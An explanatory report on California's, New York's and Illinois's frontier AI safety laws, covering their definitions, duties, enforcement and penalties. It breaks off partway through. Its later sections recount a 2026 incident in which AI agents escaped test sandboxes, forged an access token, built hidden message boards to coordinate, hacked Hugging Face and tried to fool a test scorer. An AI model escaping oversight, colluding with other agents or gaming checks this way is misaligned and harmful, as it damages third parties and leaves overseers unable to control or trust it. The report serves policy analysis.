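# State AI safety laws in the United States: how they are carried out and how compliance could be verified

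## What do the state AI safety laws require?

State AI safety laws in the United States require developers of the most powerful AI models to write, publish and follow a plan for managing the risk of a catastrophe, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Three states have such laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) and most of Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) take effect on 1 January 2027. Only the Illinois law requires a yearly audit by an outside party.

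The three laws apply to a small number of companies and address only harms involving mass casualties or at least a billion dollars of damage. Separate state rules cover hiring algorithms, companion chatbots and deepfakes. The three laws closely resemble each other, often word for word, because New York and Illinois adopted much of California's text.

### From SB 1047 to SB 315

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill much broader than anything now in force. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. According to *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, by Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, critics objected to new liability for harms that AI causes and to requirements that developers build a "shutdown" capability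 into their models and that cloud-computing firms check who their customers are. *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) attributes the veto to objections from the technology industry.

Newsom then commissioned a group of scholars to work out what a better law might be based on. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), published that June, offered eight principles "rooted in an ethos of 'trust but verify.'" Swift (2025), in *California AI report urges 'trust-but-verify' rules for most powerful models*, highlighted the scholars' finding of "systemic opacity in key areas" of AI development and their call for independent assessment of what models might do. Wiener's second bill, SB 53, drew on the report, though legislators removed an audit requirement before the final vote. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September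 2025.

New York's legislature had already passed a different kind of bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. This first version covered developers that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing across their frontier models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). It set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, which still appear in the copy of the old text in Counsel Stack's *N.Y. General Business § 1422* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 but negotiated a "chapter amendment", a follow-up bill that rewrites a law the governor has just approved. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It repealed the whole article and replaced it with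 a text that follows SB 53 nearly clause by clause, so 2025 summaries of the RAISE Act describe the old text. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026), checked on 10 November 2026, still gives the effective date as 1 January 2027.

Illinois moved faster, with its Senate passing SB 315 on 21 May 2026 and the General Assembly adopting it on 29 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*. Capitol News Illinois reported that Governor JB Pritzker signed it in Chicago on a Monday, which matches 6 July rather than the 7 July date some law firms give. At the signing, he complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass anything similar. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing "the same core regulatory template".

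### Which models and which companies

The shared template is easiest to see in the definitions, which are almost identical in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the replacement text of the RAISE Act that the New York State Senate (2026) printed as bill S. 8828, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

All three start from the *foundation model*, an AI model that was trained on a broad data set, produces general-purpose output and can be adapted to many different tasks, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. A *frontier model* is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. An operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication or addition.

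None of the acts gives a method for counting. Engineers commonly estimate the computing in a training run with a rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and word fragments it learns from. The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token: about two (a multiplication and an addition) when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training software works out how to correct the error. The estimate counts only active parameters because many large models use only part of their parameters on any given token. For a model with 4 × 10^11 active parameters (400 billion) and a training set of 5 × 10^13 tokens (50 trillion), the estimate is 6 × 4 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is 20% above the 10^26 threshold.

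The total must include the computing used for the original run and for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and is adjusted according to how well it does. Suppose the same developer had stopped the first run at 35 trillion tokens, using 8.4 × 10^25 operations, which is under the threshold. If it then used another 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total would reach 1.04 × 10^26 and the model would become a frontier model. Developers are putting more and more computing into this later training, so a threshold that applied only to the first run would be easy to avoid.

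A *frontier developer* is anyone who trains, or starts to train, such a model. The California and New York texts add that the person "has used, or intends to use" that much computing, so the definition can apply before training is finished. The same wording probably excludes a small firm that lightly fine-tunes someone else's finished model, since that firm did not itself use the 10^26 operations. Companies that do no such training are more clearly excluded. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the New York law does not cover firms that only use, license, host or build applications on other companies' models. New York also exempts Empire AI, a public research consortium, and its accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research on AI.

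Most of the duties apply only to *large frontier developers*, which are frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, so if an AI laboratory is part of a big corporation, the whole group's revenue counts. A start-up frontier developer with billions in investment but little revenue would not qualify as large.

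The weakness of a threshold in operations is that it measures the computing that went into a model, not what the model can do. When Singer and Phillips-Robins wrote in October 2025, outside analysts estimated that only a few models exceeded the threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. DeepSeek's models, from China, fell below it, although US government testers had found them far easier to hijack than comparable American models. Better training methods could also let models below the threshold gain dangerous abilities. California addresses this with a yearly review. By 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions, and it must consider whether outsiders could verify that a company is covered. At present they mostly can't, because the reports that developers publish at release don't have to include the amount of computing,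 so applying the law depends on the company's own count.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The laws are about one kind of danger. A *catastrophic risk*, in all three, is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or deployment of one, will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm has to come from a single incident, and by one of these routes:

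- the model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the model, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

The billion-dollar figure covers only property, tangible or intangible, and not other economic losses such as a fall in a company's share price. The definition excludes three kinds of risk: information available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model working with other software where the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

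The words "single incident" exclude slow harm spread over many small events, however large the total. The list is closed, so a disaster with 50 victims does not qualify either if it was caused in a way not listed.

### The duties, one by one

**The framework.** A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework, which companies usually call a safety framework or safety policy. It must cover ten topics. These include the capability thresholds the company uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk and how it assesses models against them, what safeguards it applies as a result, and how it reviews all this before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. The other topics are the use of national and international standards, outside assessors, revisions of the framework, the security of unreleased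 model weights (the parameters, which are all a thief would need to run the model), the response to incidents, internal governance, and the risks of the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. California and Illinois require a description of how the developer "approaches" each topic. New York requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, which is a somewhat stronger demand.

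The developer must review the framework once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of the change. A company can therefore change its rules before it explains why.

**The transparency report.** Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The report must give the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps they took to follow the framework. A system card, the technical document that laboratories already tend to publish with a new model, meets the requirement if it contains this information.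 Only Illinois requires the summaries to be in a machine-readable format, "to facilitate verification of model claims".

The framework has to explain how the developer decides what counts as a substantial modification, so the company writes the test that triggers its own reporting. The reporting duty begins with deployment, which in these laws means making the model available to third parties for use. A model that only the company's own staff use never triggers a report, and neither does one that the company gives to outsiders mainly for evaluation.

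**Summaries of risk from internal use.** Partly because of this gap, a large developer must separately send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In California, the developer picks the alternative schedule and notifies the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) in writing. In New York, the state office must agree to it. All three states exempt these summaries from public-records requests, and each must limit which of its staff can see them.

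**Incident reports.** Any frontier developer must report *critical safety incidents*. The laws mostly limit this term to events that have killed or injured someone or in which a catastrophic risk has led to actual harm, plus certain cases in which a model deceives its developer. California allows 15 days from discovery, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer has reason to believe an incident has occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours in all three states to notify an appropriate authority, such as the police, which may not be the office that collects ordinary reports. Members of the public can also file reports.

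California's act requires all frontier developers to report incidents, although Singer and Phillips-Robins describe the duty as applying only to large ones. In all three states, the main penalty clause covers only large developers. A smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law, but that clause provides no fine for it.

Each state can also let a developer meet its reporting duty by following a federal rule, if one at least as strict ever exists and the state designates it. Unlike the other states, Illinois would also need the federal rule to require an equivalent independent audit.

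**The ban on false statements.** Frontier developers may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The wording does not limit the ban to documents that the laws require, so it would seem to cover a blog post or an executive's testimony too.

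Developers may redact parts of what they publish to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must then describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

**Whistleblower channels.** California and Illinois prohibit frontier developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. Developers also can't use contracts to prevent these reports. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who made a report monthly updates, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter, except anyone accused in the report. In California, if an employee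 shows in court that a protected report contributed to the company's action against them, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. The amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

The weakness of SB 53's whistleblower protections is that they cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer elsewhere in the company who discovers a problem has to rely on general employment law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised late amendments to the bill for narrowing eligibility in this way. Illinois avoided part of this problem by amending its general Whistleblower Act, which now protects any employee who discloses a violation of SB 315 in good faith.

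**Registration and audit.** New York and Illinois prohibit a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, contacts and owners. A private company must list everyone who holds 5 percent or more or has held that much in the past five years, while a listed company must list only holders of 50 percent or more. Registered developers share the cost of running the law, and the state publishes a list of who has filed. California has no register. Only Illinois requires a yearly independent audit, in which a third party with no financial stake in the developer must examine its compliance with the framework, release and disclosure rules.

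### Deadlines, recipients and penalties

Side by side, the texts of the California Legislature, the New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly yield the following.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, except for framework and audit |
| Safety framework (large developers) | From 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |
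| Transparency report at release (all frontier developers) | From 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Summaries of internal-use risk (large developers) | Every three months or other reasonable schedule, to Cal OES | Same interval, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Same interval, to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; from 1 January 2027 |
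| Critical safety incidents (all frontier developers) | 15 days, to Cal OES | 72 hours, to the same office | 72 hours, to the same agency and the attorney general; from 1 January 2027 |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | None | Yes, from 1 January 2027 |
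| Registration (large developers) | None | Renewal every two years | Yearly renewal, from 1 January 2027 |
| Independent audit (large developers) | None | None | Yearly, from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies as large, whichever is later |
| Maximum civil penalty (large developers) | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
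| Penalty for failing to register | None | $1,000 a day, plus unpaid fees | $1,000 a day, plus unpaid fees |
| State's first yearly report on incidents | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |

In each state, only the attorney general can sue for the main civil penalties. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company at the bottom of the "large" bracket, and far less for the biggest developers.

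Section 99 of the Illinois act puts the statute into force on 1 January 2027. Only section 10(a), on the framework, and section 10(d), on the audit, carry a later date. The transparency report, the internal-use summaries, the ban on false statements, incident reporting and the whistleblower rules have no date of their own, so they begin with the act. For registration, section 18 expressly repeats the January 2027 date. Law firms have described these dates differently. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* refers to "many substantive compliance obligations beginning in 2028", while Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* refers more cautiously to "certain obligations", including the audit.

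During 2027, the law's first year, Illinois requires a large developer to summarise, at each release, the risk assessments it made under its framework, but does not yet require it to have a framework. This gap probably makes little practical difference, since developers subject to California's law have had to publish a framework since January 2026.

### The company writes the rules, the law holds it to them

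None of the three laws contains a safety standard. They do not specify how dangerous a model may be, which tests a developer must run or which safeguards are good enough. The binding requirement is to "comply with" the framework a developer writes for itself, and a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces a penalty. In effect, the state can judge a company by the company's own document.

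Suppose one company's framework says it will not release a model that could help a novice make a dangerous virus until two outside teams have tested the safeguards. If the company releases such a model after only one team's test, it has broken the law and faces a fine of up to $1 million. If a competitor's framework says it consults outside experts "where appropriate", the competitor could release an equally capable model with no outside test, quite possibly without breaking the law.

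*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends this approach as a response to an "evidence dilemma": AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Companies hold much of the technical knowledge, so SB 53 relies on them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and gives public bodies the means to verify their claims. Legislators can then write better rules as evidence accumulates. Singer was a lead writer of the California Report and so is not neutral, but the argument can be judged on its merits. A legislature that had written detailed test requirements into law in 2024 would very likely be rewriting them now.

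The argument against this approach, as the example shows, is that precise promises carry more legal risk than vague ones, so the penalty gives lawyers a reason to make the text vague. Some parts of the laws work against this. Frameworks are public, so customers, journalists and rivals can compare them, and a company that weakens its framework has to publish a reason. New York's attorney general can cite the law's words "in detail" against a vague framework, and the state's new office can make rules and consider further reporting requirements. Nobody yet knows how much all this will restrain a company that would rather commit to little.

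The laws differ in how much verification they provide for. California officials receive incident reports, summaries that companies write about themselves, and whatever employees choose to tell them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* had called for independent assessment, but SB 53 only requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors and how much those assessors were involved in a given release. Only Illinois requires an independent examiner to check what a company tells the public. In February 2026, about a month after SB 53 took effect, Wiener predicted that audits could return to California's law under the state's next governor, Broadband Breakfast reported.

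## Who enforces the laws, and what have they done so far?

Each state divides the work between an agency that collects reports and an attorney general who can sue. California's law was the only one in force by November 2026, and the state does not appear to have sought a penalty under it. Attorney General Rob Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, is California's biggest action against a frontier developer, but it relies on older laws about unfair business practices and public nuisance.

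### What the agencies can and can't do

Cal OES, which mostly deals with earthquakes, fires and floods, runs California's system for reporting incidents. Under SB 53, a report must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. Cal OES also receives the confidential summaries of risk from internal use. It may share incident reports with the governor, the Legislature, other state agencies or the federal government after considering the risks to trade secrets and security.

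SB 53 does not let Cal OES inspect a company's systems, demand the test results behind a summary, or order a company to change its safety framework. The office can make rules about which federal requirements may replace California's reporting duty, but it can't use that power to define a good framework. The Department of Technology has even less power. It can recommend changes to the law's definitions, but only the Legislature can adopt them.

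California's attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, and employees can report violations to him, among other officials. He can also issue an investigative subpoena, a legal order to hand over documents or answer questions. This power comes from general California law rather than SB 53, and he has to ask a court to enforce the subpoena if a company doesn't comply. SB 53 helps a little, because the attorney general knows that unredacted versions of a developer's published documents should exist.

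New York makes a new office within the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, responsible for collecting information. The office can make rules, so the state may be able to ask for better information without passing another law.

In Illinois, developers send incident reports to both the emergency management agency and the attorney general, the official who can sue, so both learn of an incident at the same time. California's attorney general relies on Cal OES to pass reports on, unless he hears of an incident some other way. California exempts incident reports and the internal-use summaries from public-records requests.

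None of these bodies appears to have published how many people work on the frontier laws or what the work costs. SB 53 charges developers no fee. Registered developers in New York and Illinois will each pay a share of the cost, but the shares don't seem to be public. They could matter more than the fines. If an office cost $5 million a year and five companies split the bill equally, each would pay $1 million every year, as much as the maximum penalty for a first violation.

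### California's first year

Bonta said in late 2025 that he planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's new AI laws, according to *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, written for the law firm Jenner & Block by Cease, Weaver and colleagues (2025). The number he has hired is not public. The cover of the OpenAI complaint names eight state lawyers besides Bonta, which gives some idea of the effort one case takes.

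The same office has a lot of other AI work. In January 2026, Bonta opened an investigation into sexual images that people had made with xAI's Grok model without the consent of those depicted. According to the California Attorney General's announcement of the OpenAI subpoena, his department is also preparing to enforce new laws on companion chatbots and toys that contain chatbots.

Cal OES has recruited at least one specialist, Michael Chen, who worked at the University of Oxford when he helped write *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues. Two other contributors to the report have joined companies that the agency may have to deal with. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar went to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who was on the report's advisory group, went to OpenAI. Few people understand both frontier AI and the law, and the companies recruit them too.

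Outsiders can't yet tell how many incident reports Cal OES has received. The agency's first yearly report, with anonymized and combined information about incidents, isn't due until 2027. In one decision that became public, the state said that the July 2026 hack of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

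Governor Newsom responded to growing concern about AI with an executive order to speed up the state's oversight. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that the order calls for research into a "kill switch" for AI agents that escape control, and that Newsom has also signed two bills meant to strengthen safeguards. On kill switches, the order is much weaker than SB 1047, the bill he vetoed in 2024, would have been. A governor can tell state agencies to study a shutdown mechanism, but only a statute could require every frontier developer to install one.

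### From investigation to lawsuit

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July 2026. City & State PA (2026) reported that in August 2026 a coalition of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company might have broken state and federal laws, including consumer protection and data privacy laws.

Bonta opened his own formal investigation in early September. He already had some leverage over OpenAI from 2025, when he cleared its corporate restructuring in return for a binding agreement. The agreement's terms included an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes reporting by Politico, adds that Bonta said he was checking the AI industry's compliance with consumer protection, antitrust, data security,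 privacy and civil rights laws.

The subpoena followed, most probably on 30 September. CBS News places Bonta's statement on that day, a Wednesday, and *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that his office later dated the subpoena to September. A newspaper website reprinted his announcement on 2 October with the words "yesterday served", which would suggest 1 October, but the announcement was probably a day old when the website reprinted it.

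Bonta sued less than seven weeks later, in San Francisco Superior Court. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and up to 100 people or companies that the state may name later. The state alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from models while training and experimenting with them, assured the public that it kept these tests under strict control, and then missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that agents gained administrator access to critical systems inside OpenAI, and that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

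OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the figure is higher than what OpenAI had disclosed publicly and what outside researchers had found.

Bonta nevertheless accuses the company of obstructing his investigation. He alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to do so. He also said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem every major AI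 laboratory had identified.

There is some evidence for both accounts. The state learned about the 80 incidents, which is more than anyone outside the company knew before. But if Bonta's description of the documents is right, the state's strongest investigative tool has so far given his staff little they could use to check what happened in each incident. No court has ruled on any of this.

### Why Bonta used older laws

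The cover page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two statutes. Section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code is the core of the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Section 3494 of the Civil Code lets public officials act to end a public nuisance, a harm or interference that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people.

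SB 53 is not on the cover page, and it is not one of the two claims that IBTimes UK describes. The state could still argue that OpenAI broke SB 53 without making a separate claim, because the word "unlawful" in the Unfair Competition Law allows a plaintiff to treat a breach of another statute as unfair competition. IBTimes UK, KPBS and the Los Angeles Times don't mention such an argument in their accounts of the suit.

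Bonta's reasons for choosing these laws have to be inferred, but comparing the statutes suggests several. SB 53 doesn't require a company to test its models safely. To use it against careless testing, the state would have to show that OpenAI had broken a promise in its framework or made a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state can challenge misleading assurances about testing whether or not they concern catastrophic risk.

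The older laws also offer remedies other than fines, which are the only remedy in SB 53's penalty clause. The state wants a court to make OpenAI install monitoring systems and secure its testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). It also wants OpenAI to return money gained through unfair competition and to give up profits made through the alleged misconduct (*disgorgement*).

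Other plaintiffs have sued under the same kinds of law. Florida is not one of the three states with frontier laws, but its Attorney General has sued OpenAI under the state's deceptive-practices statute and asked the court to end a "dangerous public nuisance". Four days before Bonta's suit, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's Unfair Competition Law, in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Private groups like these can't sue for SB 53's penalties. Because the nonprofits sued five companies, their suit also weakens OpenAI's complaint about being singled out, at least as a description of the litigation as a whole.

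The older laws fit AI testing poorly because they weren't written for it. To decide a nuisance claim, a judge has to weigh the potential harm of unsafe testing against its social value, and much of that harm hasn't happened yet. A judge may well hesitate to call a risk of future cyberattacks a nuisance, or to write security rules for an AI laboratory. The older laws also don't require regular disclosure, as SB 53 does, so the state has to learn that something went wrong before it can use them.

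### How much does a $1 million fine deter?

The maximum fine is the same whatever the size of the company. The table shows one maximum fine as a share of a company's yearly revenue, and how long the company would take to earn that much.

| Yearly revenue | $1 million (California; first violation in New York and Illinois) | $3 million (later violations in New York and Illinois) |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 0.2%, or about 18 hours of revenue | 0.6%, or about 53 hours |
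| $5 billion | 0.02%, or about 1 hour 45 minutes | 0.06%, or about 5 hours |
| $40 billion | 0.0025%, or about 13 minutes | 0.0075%, or about 39 minutes |

A company deciding whether to break a promise would compare the fine with the cost of keeping it. Suppose a developer's framework requires another month of safety tests, and releasing the model a month early would bring in an extra $50 million. If the state were certain to catch the company and fine it $1 million, the company would still be $49 million better off. With a 10% chance of being caught, the expected fine falls to $100,000. The state could seek more fines by proving more violations, but it would need at least 50 to cancel the gain, even if detection were certain. SB 53 doesn't specify whether a failure that lasts for months counts as one violation or many.

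The fines in the OpenAI case aren't obviously larger. Bonta is asking for $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000. Counting each of the roughly 700 agents that allegedly attacked Hugging Face would give $3.5 million. If the court agreed to count each misled customer instead, the total could be much larger. For example, 100,000 customers would make it $500 million.

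The usual reply is that reputational damage, court orders and liability under other laws deter companies more than fines do. I think this is mostly right.

A court order to rebuild a testing environment could delay a company's work for months. Disgorgement, which requires a company to give up profits it made by breaking the law, grows with the profits at stake, whereas SB 53's fine doesn't. A published framework also gives customers, investors and other plaintiffs a written promise to cite. This is one reason to agree with *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, that mandatory transparency is the right place to start with a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

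OpenAI's behaviour after the hack offers some support for the argument about reputation. According to Pusateri, the company published a technical report, strengthened its safeguards and notified the affected organizations before any court had ordered it to. But a company's reputation suffers only from failures that people know about. Although the public learned of the Hugging Face attack within weeks, it learned of the more than 80 losses of control only when the state sued. A company that expects its failures to stay private has much less to fear from customers or other plaintiffs, and for those failures the small fine and the small chance of detection may be most of the deterrent.

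### Decisions still open in the three states

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues argue that California's early choices in carrying out SB 53 will shape how the state manages AI risk for years. They point to decisions about which companies the law should cover, how detailed safety frameworks should be, and how officials should sort information about incidents.

The Department of Technology must make its first recommendations on which developers the law should cover by 1 January 2027. A lower computing threshold would bring in more developers, including some with capable models that cost less to train, but it would give Cal OES more reports to review. A higher threshold would keep that workload small but might exclude a dangerous model.

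The level of detail in frameworks is harder for California to control. Cal OES has no power to set a standard for them, so the state's main options are to persuade companies, have the attorney general test a vague framework in court, or amend the law. If New York's office uses its rule-making power to publish clear expectations, developers may well write one framework to meet them and use it in California too.

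Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also want California to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", meaning the people and organizations able to test models and judge companies' claims, and to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They add that the present system may not deal well with AI that fully automates AI research and so speeds up its own improvement. This work could happen largely inside a company, but the state's regular source of information is a summary the company writes about itself every few months.

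New York has the tightest schedule. By 1 January 2027, its new office needs a register of large developers, a way to divide its costs among them, a secure channel for confidential summaries, and staff who can respond to incident reports, which may arrive within 72 hours of an incident's discovery. Illinois needs most of the same things by then, but the framework and audit duties there don't begin until 2028.

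If the five companies in the nonprofits' lawsuit all count as large frontier developers and send summaries every three months, each state will receive about 20 a year, which a small team could read in a few weeks. Checking whether the summaries are true would require people who know how the tests work and, in many cases, access to evidence that the companies haven't sent.

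## Why did California's law not require a report of the 2026 AI-agent hack?

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face because, according to Cal OES, the attack fell below the law's threshold. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe, and the attack isn't known to have caused any of these. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer, and whether it applied is less clear than the state's short answer suggests.

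### How a hacking test became an attack

Hugging Face runs a widely used website for sharing AI models and data sets. The attack on it grew out of ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each task gives an AI agent (a model that can run commands and use software tools) a program with a known flaw. The agent must use the flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it broke in. OpenAI switched off its usual filters against hacking to measure what its models could do. It relied instead on sandboxes, isolated computing environments that were supposed to keep agents off the open internet. The sandboxes shared one service, Artifactory, which supplied software packages.

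Agents had been misusing Artifactory since the spring, according to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report. On 8 May, during training, an agent that couldn't open some linked files tried to trick Artifactory into fetching them from the internet. Four days later, another agent left a note there asking other agents for a missing file. By 26 May, agents were exchanging notes and using a flaw in Artifactory to get online, and an internal team noticed some of this at the time. On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over Artifactory with the help of a forged access token. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop.

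Traffic from the agents crashed Artifactory on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the flaws it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as having missed several warnings and failed to act on them. That seems fair for May and June. OpenAI did act in July, but the leaders responsible for incident response didn't realise how much the agents were communicating with one another.

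The new round of tests started tens of thousands of agents. By 8 July some of them had built another message board, this time by writing messages in folder names. By 13 July the board had roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI let them study its records within agreed limits.

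On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public data set and posted them on the board. Early the next day an agent uploaded a data set designed to make Hugging Face's servers reveal their files, and by the afternoon agents were running code on those servers. About 700 agents joined the attack. An unreleased research model powered roughly 95% of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public, powered the rest. The agents ran code on 41 of the production "workers" that process data sets for Hugging Face, and downloaded four private code repositories.

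Most of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish, and Hugging Face shut out the others on 13 July. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI made its own announcement on 21 July.

Wijk and colleagues examined the agents' recorded reasoning and concluded that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool an automated scorer. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how the test generated its flags, so they could already produce the right answer. But they believed that a scorer would read their transcripts, the logs of what they had done, and reject any flag they had obtained in the wrong way. Many of them had tasks that no one could solve in the intended way. OpenAI had never set up such a check, and the agents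 could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had. Press accounts, including KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* and one from Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, often say instead that the agents wanted the answers to the test. OpenAI similarly says that agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions and other material relevant to their tasks.

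This second explanation is better supported because it rests on about 1,300 transcripts, although the investigators had to rely on AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the reading. It also matters for SB 53, because an agent could falsify its logs to fool a scorer.

Hugging Face was one of several victims in 2026. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had gained access to outside organizations' production systems, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. SB 53 didn't cover those incidents either, according to Mission Local. A day before OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, it also disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

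### Applying the definition

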